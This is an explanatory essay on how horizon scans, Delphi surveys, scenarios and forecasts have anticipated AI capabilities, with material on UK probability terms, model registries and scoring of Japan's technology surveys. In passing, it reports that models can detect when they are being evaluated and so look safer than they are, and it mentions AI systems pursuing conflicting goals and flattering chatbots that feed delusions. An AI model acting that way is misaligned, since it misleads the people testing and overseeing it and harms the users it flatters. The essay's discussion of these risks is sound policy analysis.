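# How well horizon-scanning exercises have anticipated AI capabilities before release

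## Horizon scans, release dates and registries

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and it usually produces a list. Governments and companies have run scans on subjects as varied as health technology, environmental policy and kitchen appliances, and more recently academics and officials have run them on artificial intelligence (AI). The people who pay for a scan hope to gain lead time, the interval between a published warning and the event it warned of, because a ministry has more options if it hears of a danger a year ahead than if it learns of it from the news.

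AI developers release new general-purpose models every few weeks or months, and each may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. An official who wants to act before a dangerous model reaches the public needs some idea of which abilities to watch for, and roughly when.

In *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, Cuhls (2020), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, gives the definition of horizon scanning that the European Commission used, "the systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". The signs may be trends, persistent problems, faint hints of change ("weak signals") or improbable events with large effects ("wild cards"). Cuhls stresses that scanning is only the first part of foresight, a distinction that clients often miss. Scanning only supplies information, while foresight is the wider family of structured work on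 the future and goes on to debate, priorities and strategy. Her team examined 27 scanning programmes, some using human scouts and others using software to search the web. Even in the automated programmes, a person had to choose the keywords.

### From signals to a list

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024) is a manual that British civil servants can follow to run a horizon scan. It was published by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers. Organisers first recruit a group of scanners, no more than ten to begin with, and agree where to look: journals, foreign newspapers, social media and other people's scans. Each scanner writes about a page a week on something new and why it might matter, so ten scanners have some sixty notes after six weeks. In a workshop, the group sorts the notes, places each development on a grid of likelihood against impact, and picks perhaps four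 to eight for the report. GO-Science wants improbable developments to stay in if their effects would be large. The report may therefore include developments that the group doesn't expect to happen, which makes it harder to judge a scan by counting how many items came true.

Academic scans of AI rely more on expert panels. For *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, Beard, Roehrick and colleagues assembled 27 specialists from Britain and the United States, who investigated and submitted 72 candidate issues. The panellists scored a selection in private, discussed the candidates, and then scored the whole set again. Their combined second scores produced a shortlist of 14 issues, including students losing basic skills when they hand their thinking to AI, and AI companions becoming a student's main educational relationship.

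Beard and colleagues wanted neglected issues, so they set out to remove immediate concerns that already had broad agreement and high-level attention. An issue may therefore be missing from their list because nobody thought of it or because it was already widely recognised. They also chose not to list the issues in order of importance, because they worried that this would suggest more precision than the scores supported. They grouped the issues only by whether they were likely to emerge within five years or to take longer, which gives readers little help in predicting the year.

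Some items on these lists cannot be checked against later events. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues worked with 33 participants and identified 12 issues about military uses of AI to enhance human performance. The nature of brain-to-brain interfaces, for example, is a philosophical question, though events will settle another of the issues, whether attackers can hack neural devices that connect to AI.

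### Surveys, scenarios and forecasts

A Delphi survey puts questions to experts in several rounds. Between rounds, respondents see the group's anonymised answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts assessed 24 risk categories from an existing catalogue rather than looking for new risks. They were asked how severe each might become over five years, who was exposed and who should act. A Delphi can also generate items, and the GO-Science version opens by asking each panellist for about ten ideas. Beard and colleagues borrowed the method's anonymity and repeated scoring for their scan, but added open discussion and did not push the panel towards consensus.

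Saeri and colleagues' panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The panel's percentages describe what its members believed, and the organisers caution against treating them as forecasts. They chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate prediction, and some panellists had put themselves forward. They add that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do.

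A scenario is a consistent story of one possible future, normally without a probability. In the GO-Science method, a group picks two important uncertainties, treats them as axes, and describes the world in each of the four quadrants. According to the manual, none of the four worlds will come about. It would therefore be unfair to mark a scenario wrong for not coming true, but one can still check whether any of the four included the development that turned out to matter.

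A probability forecast commits the forecaster to much more than a horizon scan does, because it must specify an event, a date and a probability. GO-Science uses "forecasting" mainly for models that extend past trends. It warns that these models become less reliable over longer periods because they assume the underlying system stays the same. Forecasters of AI also rely on judgement, and many use it alongside such models.

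### The British probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts work with something between a vague word and a bare number. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and analysts across government now use an updated form, the probability yardstick. It bears on AI because the government applied it in 2023 to systems that generate text, images and other content. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives these ranges:

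| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts prefer words to figures because a figure such as 55% looks more exact than the evidence behind most of their judgements. Each word has a probability range so that readers interpret it as the analyst intended. Analysts now also give a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which describes how well supported the judgement is rather than how probable the event is. The 2023 annex has no such ratings.

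On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, which is higher than the word suggests in ordinary speech, so about three in ten events that analysts call unlikely should happen. When the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", it gave this roughly a three-in-ten chance. It also judged that open-weight models (open-source, in the annex's wording), whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were "highly unlikely", or 10–20% likely, to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. Showing that an analyst erred at either level takes a series of judgements and a method of scoring them, because a single surprise is not enough evidence.

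The scale also has gaps, since no term covers 22% or 53%. A bigger problem is that much of the annex doesn't use the scale's terms. For example, "By 2026 synthetic media could comprise a large proportion of online content" gives a date but no probability. UK government guidance from 2025 advises analysts against this kind of wording, with "might" as its example.

### Capability, use and harm

Items on these lists may describe a capability, a use or a harm, and often combine them. A capability is what a system can do when someone competent tests it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A use is what people actually do with the system, including crime. A harm is the damage that results.

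Saeri and colleagues' category of dangerous capabilities covers abilities of the AI system itself, such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design. They put weapons and cyberattacks in a separate category, which requires a person to use AI as a tool. They rate harm on its own scale, from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic means, for instance, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. They concede that the two categories overlap in practice, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

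A capability, its use and the resulting harm can have dates years apart. When the UK government wrote its annex in 2023, generative AI had already proved able to persuade people on political issues. Its use to produce more disinformation and target it better still depended on how many propagandists adopted the tools, and the government expected the risk to grow up to 2025 as adoption widened. The expected harm, a loss of public trust in government, was later still, around 2026, when synthetic media might make up much of what people see online. At the end of 2023, someone assessing an item that read only "AI and disinformation" could therefore have marked it as already true, under way or still to come.

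In the same annex, the government judged that generative AI can assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. An attacker would still need components, equipment and practical skill, and the government thought it almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks up to 2025. A forecaster could therefore be right about the capability even if no attack followed for years.

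The three do not always come in that order. Saeri and colleagues allow for unintended harm without misuse, caused by an accident or by a system that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. And an organisation that builds a chatbot prone to "hallucinations" (false statements in a confident tone) into a critical service is using it for something it lacks the capability to do.

### What comes before release

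"Before release" is also imprecise, because a model passes through several stages and different people can see it at each. First, the developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers can test unfinished versions during training. Employees then start using the model for tasks such as writing code, and this internal use may go on for months while nobody outside knows the model exists. Some models never get past this stage. Next, the developer gives limited access to chosen customers or outside testers. Public release opens the model to anyone with an account or, if it is an open-weight model, to anyone who downloads it. In the last stage, copying, outsiders modify a downloaded model, train their own on the answers of a closed one, or work out independently how to build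 something equally capable.

Strictly defined, a model's release date is the first date people outside its developer can use it. This date often falls during a period of limited access before the public launch.

A warning can therefore come half a year before launch and still describe a capability that the developer's own staff already know about. The UK government considered it highly likely (80–90% on its yardstick) that governments would not have full insight into private-sector progress. Officials who scan published material are therefore partly forecasting and partly guessing what already exists inside companies.

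For some dangers, the date when other people get a copy of a model's parameters matters more than the date of release. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can do none of this once others have the parameters. In 2023 the government expected that open-weight models would almost certainly improve but would probably stay behind the best commercial ones. Such a lag gives anyone who notices a capability in a frontier model more time to prepare before open-weight models have it.

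### What a registry needs to know

A model registry is an official database in which developers must register themselves or their qualifying models, ideally before release. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed national registries for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Before deploying a model publicly, developers would report its size, the data and computing power used to train it, its functions and the results of any safety tests, though their own staff may have started using it long before. China's existing registry gives developers until ten days after publication to register. The proposal would not require developers to obtain a licence or meet safety standards, so the registries would mainly provide information.

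Deciding which AI models must be registered requires a forecast. The American registry for dangerous germs and toxins has a list of named substances, so a laboratory can check whether it holds one, but no comparable list exists for AI. McKernon and colleagues thought that sensitive tests of capability would ideally determine which models developers must register. They judged the tests of 2024 inadequate, so they proposed using model size, training data and training compute (the number of arithmetical operations that training takes) instead. They would set the threshold just above the most capable models of the day, with extra caution about specialised models in high-risk fields such as biotechnology and nuclear security. These choices rest on predictions that larger models will be the dangerous ones, that serious danger begins a little above the present level, and that biology and nuclear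 work are among the fields to watch. If the predictions are wrong, the registry will fill with harmless models and miss a small model with an unforeseen ability. McKernon and colleagues also expected a registry to improve forecasting by giving officials figures on what developers were building. Those figures would help officials revise the thresholds later, but they have to set the first ones using the scans and forecasts they already have.

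## Four views of what advance lists of capabilities are worth

Officials who have to set a registry's first thresholds from forecasts face a problem that David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. Early on, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposals for dealing with it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise their systems quickly, outsiders cannot see how the systems work, and the same system spreads across many sectors.

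A list of coming capabilities is meant to supply some of the missing knowledge while control is still easy. People hold four views of how well such lists do this, and some researchers hold two of them at once.

### Experts name the main dangers in time to act

One view is that lists are worth acting on because experts can name the main dangers years ahead and societies mostly fail by reacting late. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) applies this view to AI. Its 25 authors concede that they don't know how AI will develop or how long it will take, but they say what to look for: systems that can copy themselves without help, persuade people on a large scale, break into computers, develop weapons or put pandemic pathogens within wide reach. They argue that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", and that governments,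 which took decades to confront climate change, may not have that long with AI. When the University of Oxford announced the paper, co-author Jan Brauner urged people to prepare now for risks that may seem like science fiction, such as AI systems hacking into essential networks. He pointed out that nuclear weapons and the internet had gone from science fiction to reality in a matter of years.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend the use of predictions as evidence, which some policymakers reject. They argue that good policy has always drawn on simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with the past as well as on observed harm. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and Bommasani and colleagues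 admit that the science of AI is immature. They report that some experts expect serious harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control within months, while others think it is decades away.

The historical argument comes from environmental health. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos in 1898, and the Netherlands banned it in 1993. A Dutch ban in 1965 would have prevented 34,000 deaths and saved 41 billion guilders, according to an estimate in slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on the economics of climate change. The European Environment Agency collected many such cases in two volumes called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter in the second volume, repeats a conclusion from the first that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.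 If so, the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma is often an excuse for not acting. The second volume also advises policymakers to respond faster to early warnings, particularly for large-scale emerging technologies, according to PreventionWeb's summary.

Asbestos is an imperfect parallel, though, because it had already harmed people by 1906, when a doctor assured a British government inquiry that factories now took care over the dust and so "the disease" was less likely than before. A list of AI capabilities may concern things that no system can yet do.

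Acting on warnings also means acting on some false ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken mandatory measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk didn't exist. Four cases met this standard: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The four mistakes mainly cost money, although the measures against swine flu also led to some deaths.

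A commentary from Cambridge Network, a British business association, attacked the definition of a false alarm, which covers only alarms that a government acted on. The objection has some force, because Hansen and Tickner set aside the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism when no regulation followed. Anyone marking a list of predictions would have to count it as wrong. But critics of regulation had picked most of the 88 cases as examples of overreaction, and real risks still outnumbered genuine false alarms by about seven to one. The count is good evidence that governments seldom regulate dangers that don't exist, but it doesn't show how often expert warnings come true.

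### Lists get the kind of danger right and the date wrong

Bengio and colleagues also trust experts to name the dangers but not to predict when they will arrive. They want governments to adopt policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that strict requirements take effect if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Until such laws exist, they ask companies to make "if-then" commitments, which state the specific safety measures a company will take if it finds specific dangerous capabilities in its models.

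In this arrangement, a list determines what to test for. Developers turn each item into a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, and decide in advance what result will oblige them to act. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Google, which set the critical level for hacking at a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack roughly tenfold. Google also set a lower alert threshold, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed it, so later versions might reach the critical level within a few months. Google learned this timing from the test, though it needed someone to have listed hacking first.

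This is a neat answer to Collingridge, because legislators and companies write the rules while control is still easy, and the restrictions apply only once there is evidence for them. But it relies heavily on the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that an evaluation can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. They therefore ask for large safety margins and want developers to bear the burden of proof by making a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so they may look safer in tests than they are.

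Even a company that tests its models may have to act without a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A developer who waits for test results also gets no warning of dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### Foresight is not prediction

Many people who do this work for governments say they are not forecasting. Cuhls defines foresight as "the systematic debate of complex futures", deliberately using the plural. A foresight exercise considers possible and preferred futures as well as probable ones. Its main purposes are to find opportunities and to avoid futures that people now consider bad. If an exercise helped people avoid a future it described, that description would turn out to be false.

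The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI. It says the real future is likely to contain elements of each scenario. It argues that where officials don't know even the range of possible outcomes, collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not settle the matter. Officials can still test a draft policy against each scenario to see where it fails. If a policy works only when AI progress slows down, a minister should know that, however likely a slowdown is. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government so that departments can test how different interventions would change them.

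On this view, officials who have thought through enough possibilities to move quickly can escape Collingridge's dilemma without knowing what will happen. Genus and Stirling find a similar attitude in the "responsible innovation" movement, which asks scientists, funders and the public to explore a technology's possible effects while it is still young, without trying to predict them. They also find some support for this attitude in Collingridge's work. As they read him, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may be knowledge of how similar decisions went in the past, which people can have before they know much about the new technology.

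### Prepare for surprises and watch what people do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should rely much less on looking ahead. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades. They draw on two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens, who sort ways of governing a new technology by whether they operate before harm, as risk analysis and precaution do, or after it, as liability does. Resilience combines the two, with society acting beforehand to limit the damage from shocks it cannot specify. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that approaches that depend on identifying risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI.

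One of their reasons is that developers miss even failures that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. They also think probabilities don't help much. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. Nobody has such records or such a model for catastrophic AI risk, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

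Their argument also depends on the delay between a new capability and its effects. The capability has to become a product, and people and organisations have to change their habits, before it affects much. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. If benefits and harms both arrive with use, governments can watch what people do with AI and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of this watching, and complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other hostile actors use AI. The best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists found newsworthy.

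In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call technical capabilities more predictable than social effects, though people sometimes summarise their position as the claim that nobody can foresee AI's new abilities. They cite a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who was "eerily accurate" about the technology and, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. They write that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised by 2025, when they were writing. Later elections could change that verdict. Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim about abilities, saying that unforeseen ones appear as developers scale up their systems and are often discovered only after deployment.

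This position is the closest of the four to Collingridge's own. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. He distrusted large, inflexible projects with long lead times. But he also worried about entrenchment, and on that point he and the essay may disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open-weight models because wide access prevents a few companies from holding all the power. Open release keeps options open in Collingridge's sense, but nobody can reverse it.

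The evidence for slow adoption also comes largely from factories, hospitals and offices, where safety rules and old routines hold people back. It may not apply to fraudsters, who don't have to satisfy a regulator and may need only a laptop. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows for sudden increases in what attackers can do, and for the theft or release of a powerful model, but it treats them as shocks to absorb. That works if the defences are ready, and someone has to decide which to build first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include early-warning systems, and defences against risks already identified, among the measures that would help however AI develops.

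### Whether anyone should keep score

A hit rate can understate or overstate a forecast's worth. Suppose a scan warns of a new kind of fraud, banks tighten their checks and the fraud never comes. Anyone counting hits would record the warning as a failure. Collingridge described the opposite problem in energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners assume, just in case, that demand will grow, and they build power stations to meet it. Customers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct.

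These traps are good reasons not to judge a foresight exercise by its hits alone, but the hits are still worth counting. Both traps arise when people respond to a forecast, and their responses mostly affect how AI is used and what harm it does. A scenario workshop in Whitehall has very little influence on whether the next American or Chinese model can find software flaws, so it is fair to check the participants' predictions about that.

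People who reject scoring face a harder problem, because if no outcome could count against an exercise, a useless one would look the same as a good one. The Government Office for Science offers use as a sign of value, noting that departments have tested policies against its earlier AI scenarios and that demand for them remains regular. This shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that they improved any policy. An expert group advising the European Commission adopted a standard model of foresight, but Cuhls writes that there is "of course no evidence" directly linking an organisation's use of the model to success.

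Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, looked for such evidence in national programmes in Europe and elsewhere. She found few formal evaluations. These were limited in scope, and some programmes had reviewed themselves. Checks on the accuracy of predictions were "very rare", though Japan's long-running surveys were an exception. Some effects of foresight, such as new contacts between companies and universities, appear during the exercise. The ultimate effects on innovation take years to appear, and by then other policies have also had an effect, so it is hard to tell how much foresight contributed.

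Defenders of foresight can reply that the proper test is whether it improved decisions. Cassingena Harper found that evaluations gave foresight a qualified endorsement as a way to set priorities, build a common vision among organisations that don't usually work together, and make decisions more robust. She also found that it works best when the organisers have access to senior policymakers and deliver their advice in time for the policy cycle. By these standards, an exercise fails if its scenarios arrive after the minister has settled the budget, or if no department changes a plan because of them, whether or not its predictions were accurate.

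That reply is fair, but accuracy still matters. Cassingena Harper lists agreement among the benefits, but a panel can agree on the wrong danger. To show that the exercise improved a decision, an evaluator would also need to know what the department would have decided without it, which is hard to establish years later.

Some practitioners assess their past work anyway. Firetail, a British consultancy, says that the point of foresight isn't to be right, but that it is "a trade with no feedback" unless people look back at their work. *Looking back from the horizon* reviews two of Firetail's own reports, from 2014 and 2015. Its verdicts prove little, because Firetail relied on its own judgement to assess its own work and had to reconstruct what the reports had implied. Its account of how scans go wrong is more useful. A scan can be right about a trend but wrong about its pace or scale, or right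 about an outcome but wrong about how it came about or whom it affected. If a scan identifies the right danger but gives the wrong date, the error matters less to a team designing safety tests than to a legislature deciding when a law should take effect.

### Where the views part

The choice of scoring method therefore favours one view or another. If a list gets credit for naming a danger, whatever date it gives, experts will look good, and those with the vaguest predictions will look best. If it must also give the right year, Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts will look stronger. Anyone comparing the views has to score whether a list named the danger separately from whether it got the date right, and decide how specific an item must be to get credit.

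The lists can also be judged on whether they named the uses that followed. Bengio and colleagues' argument depends on their having broadly done so, at least for the most serious misuses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the lists to predict uses less well than capabilities. Lists of AI-enabled crimes that experts wrote several years ago can be compared directly with later uses.

A consistent error in forecast dates is much less troublesome than a scattered one. If capabilities regularly arrive before their forecast dates, officials can start preparing sooner and demand wider safety margins. If they regularly arrive late, early restrictions will have had drawbacks and no benefit. If the errors run in both directions with no pattern, the case for basing decisions on tests is stronger.

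The views also depend on who can foresee what is coming. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that the people closely involved in developing a young technology may be the only ones who know its possible consequences. In that case, officials could escape part of Collingridge's dilemma by asking the developers. Collingridge would have advised care, because he thought that technical experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. Bommasani and colleagues recall that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented what they knew while governments were deciding policy. Developers may also be nearly as surprised by their models as everyone else, in which case officials would learn less by asking them.

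A registry that only collects information might satisfy both Bengio and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor. Bengio and colleagues want developers to register key information about frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful models, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and compulsory reports of harmful incidents. The two groups would disagree about what should follow registration. People who want tests to decide would use test results to determine when a developer must register or submit to a check, and they need tests reliable enough for that purpose. Scenario planners could help before anyone writes that rule by asking whether it would still cover the right systems if small, cheap models became the dangerous ones.

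## What counts as a correct forecast, and how national surveys have scored

Suppose a panel lists 20 developments and 14 of them happen by the dates it gave. Over the same years, 35 developments turn out to be important, including those 14. The panel's precision, the share of its list that came true, is 70%. Its recall, the share of important developments it forecast correctly, is 40%, so a critic can truthfully say that it missed 60% of what mattered even though most of its forecasts were right. Neither figure measures lead time, which is how much notice the panel gave.

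- Precision = items that came true by the stated date ÷ all items on the list
- Recall = important developments that the list had named ÷ all important developments that occurred
- Lead time = date of the event − date of the warning

In the example, precision is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and recall is 14 ÷ 35, or 40%. If a warning was published in January 2023 and the event happened in July 2025, the lead time was two and a half years, even if the warning named the wrong year. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, measures the error in timing by subtracting the forecast date from the actual date, so an event forecast for 1990 that happened in 1987 has an error of −3 years.

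Most published hit rates measure precision, or something close to it. The assessor marks each item on the list and divides the number of hits by the number of items. To measure recall, the assessor also needs a list of everything important that happened, and somebody has to compile that list and defend what it includes. Some evaluators of scans for new medicines have done this by asking experts a few years later which products had mattered, but people who assess technology forecasts rarely try. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give military forecasters high marks but concede that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted. They consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, since a country may face the unpredicted weapon on the battlefield.

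A panel can easily inflate either its precision alone, by listing only near-certain developments, or its recall, by listing everything it can think of.

### Scoring a probability

Precision and recall treat each item as a flat statement that something will happen. For forecasts that come with a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

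Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On the British probability yardstick, "unlikely" means 25–35%, which can be scored as 30%. The forecast then scores (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, if the event does not happen, and (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if it does. A score of 0.49 is poor, but it does not prove the judgement wrong, because the analyst allowed for the event.

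Several judgements are more informative than one. If analysts call ten events unlikely, meaning a 30% chance each, and three happen, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10, or 0.21. If six happen, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Even that could be bad luck, because if the events are independent and the 30% estimates are right, six or more will happen about one time in twenty. Advances in AI are seldom independent, since one burst of progress can make several happen together. An assessor therefore needs more than ten judgements, preferably about different things.

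### Marking old forecasts

Before assessors can score old forecasts, they have to work out what the forecasters meant. Mullins, of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, led a study of 769 long-range forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team used a lexicon that gave vague terms a fixed meaning, and rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed. It excluded eight forecasts, some because they used words like "perhaps". The team could establish what had happened for only 435 of the remaining 761, because it ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence for the rest. A hit rate based on the 435 represents the whole set only if the other forecasts were similarly accurate, and forecasts of things that never happened may have left less evidence.

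Forecasts that are nearly right are also hard to score. Mullins cites a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when they reached only 36%. Calling that a failure seems harsh, and her team recorded it as partially realised. But assessors have to decide how close is close enough, and two who set different thresholds will report different hit rates for the same document.

Assessors also know how things turned out, which can affect how they interpret a vague forecast. One forecast from 1967 was that there would be "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" by 2000, and a generous judge can find something since then that fits. A judge who didn't know about later exercise fashions might have required much more. The judges who assessed this forecast disagreed about it more than about most others on the same list. Forecasters can largely prevent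 this problem by writing down, when they make the forecast, what would count as success.

A forecast may also help bring about what it predicts, as with Collingridge's power stations. In a study of Japanese technology policy, Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015) describe the country's national forecasting surveys as the first stage of a sequence that leads to official plans and then to funded programmes. When a funded technology arrives, the forecasters are partly responsible for their forecast being correct. An army can likewise order a weapon it has predicted.

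### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest national record. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has run a Delphi survey that asks experts when each of hundreds of technologies will arrive, up to thirty years ahead. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, published in 1992, had 1,149. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), explains how twelve expert panels in 2009 scored the first five surveys.

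The panels classed each topic as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. A topic counted as partially realised if only some of its elements had come true, or if it had come true on one reading but not on another. A forecast could therefore receive partial credit because it was ambiguous.

By this method, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The panels often found it hard to establish the year a topic came true and didn't compare it with the predicted year, so a technology due in 1985 that arrived in 2008 counted as a success.

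The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, separated full from partial successes in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. Its chart compares the surveys at a similar age, about twenty years after each one:

| Survey | Published | Marked | Full | Partial | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
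| Third | 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts that were fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. When partly realised forecasts are included, the totals are 64%, 84%, 71%, 71% and 68%, so the fifth survey did slightly better than the first. The figure of 70% depends heavily on these partly realised forecasts, which outnumber fully realised ones by nearly six to one in the fifth survey.

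The institute's breakdown of the topics suggests that the surveys became harder, so Japanese experts had not necessarily become worse forecasters. Experts expected about 24% of the first survey's topics in the short term, compared with under 2% of the fifth's. The fifth survey covered the period to 2020, so some of its topics were not yet due when the panels marked them in 2009. Topics about how widely people would adopt a technology also rose from 19% to 27% of the total. Adoption depends on social conditions and is hard to grade, so assessors often gave a partial mark.

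The same institute did a newer and more careful check for NISTEP, which it summarises in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The check covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, of 1997 and 2001. Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news articles. They sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts, then had specialists in each field review the verdicts. About 70% of the topics had again come true at least in part. That share was probably lowered by the inclusion of 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier panels had marked as failures. NISTEP published its own report on the topics, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, in August 2023.

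The combined figure has therefore stayed at about 70% under a stricter procedure, but it doesn't show whether the share of full successes kept falling.

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. According to Yokoo, it accounted for more than three-quarters of the unrealised topics in medicine and health. In energy, transport and construction, cost mattered nearly as much as technical difficulty, and sometimes more. In communications, another technology had often met the need first. The Japanese original of her article (2010) gives this as the reason for about 30% of the failed communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys.

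Some of those failed forecasts seem to have got the service right but the equipment wrong. Experts in the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Experts in 1987 foresaw newspapers arriving electronically by 2001, but over scrambled satellite or terrestrial broadcasts. The panels marked this as unrealised for lack of demand. The experts also foresaw optical memory cards holding more than ten gigabits, for digital books. Earlier surveys had done better where they described a service without specifying the equipment. In 1971 experts predicted a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. Although no expert used the word "internet", the assessors could see what they had in mind.

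### AI on the Japanese lists

Yokoo reports that information and communications technology topics had a high rate of full realisation, and some came true even though experts had thought them unimportant. The topics closest to AI have a more mixed record.

In 1992 experts predicted that by 2017 somebody would develop "artificial intelligence technology" that mimics the brain's thought process. The 2009 panels marked this as partially realised, eight years early. AI systems in 2009 were far weaker than today's, so the mark reflects the forecast's wording more than the experts' foresight. The panels gave no credit for another 1992 forecast, that better methods of checking software would allow companies to write large programs quickly and without errors by 2009, and blamed technical difficulty. They also marked as failed a 1977 forecast that people would be able to program computers by voice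 by 1996, and blamed low demand. People who now dictate instructions to AI coding assistants may disagree, so the verdict on a forecast can depend on when somebody marks it.

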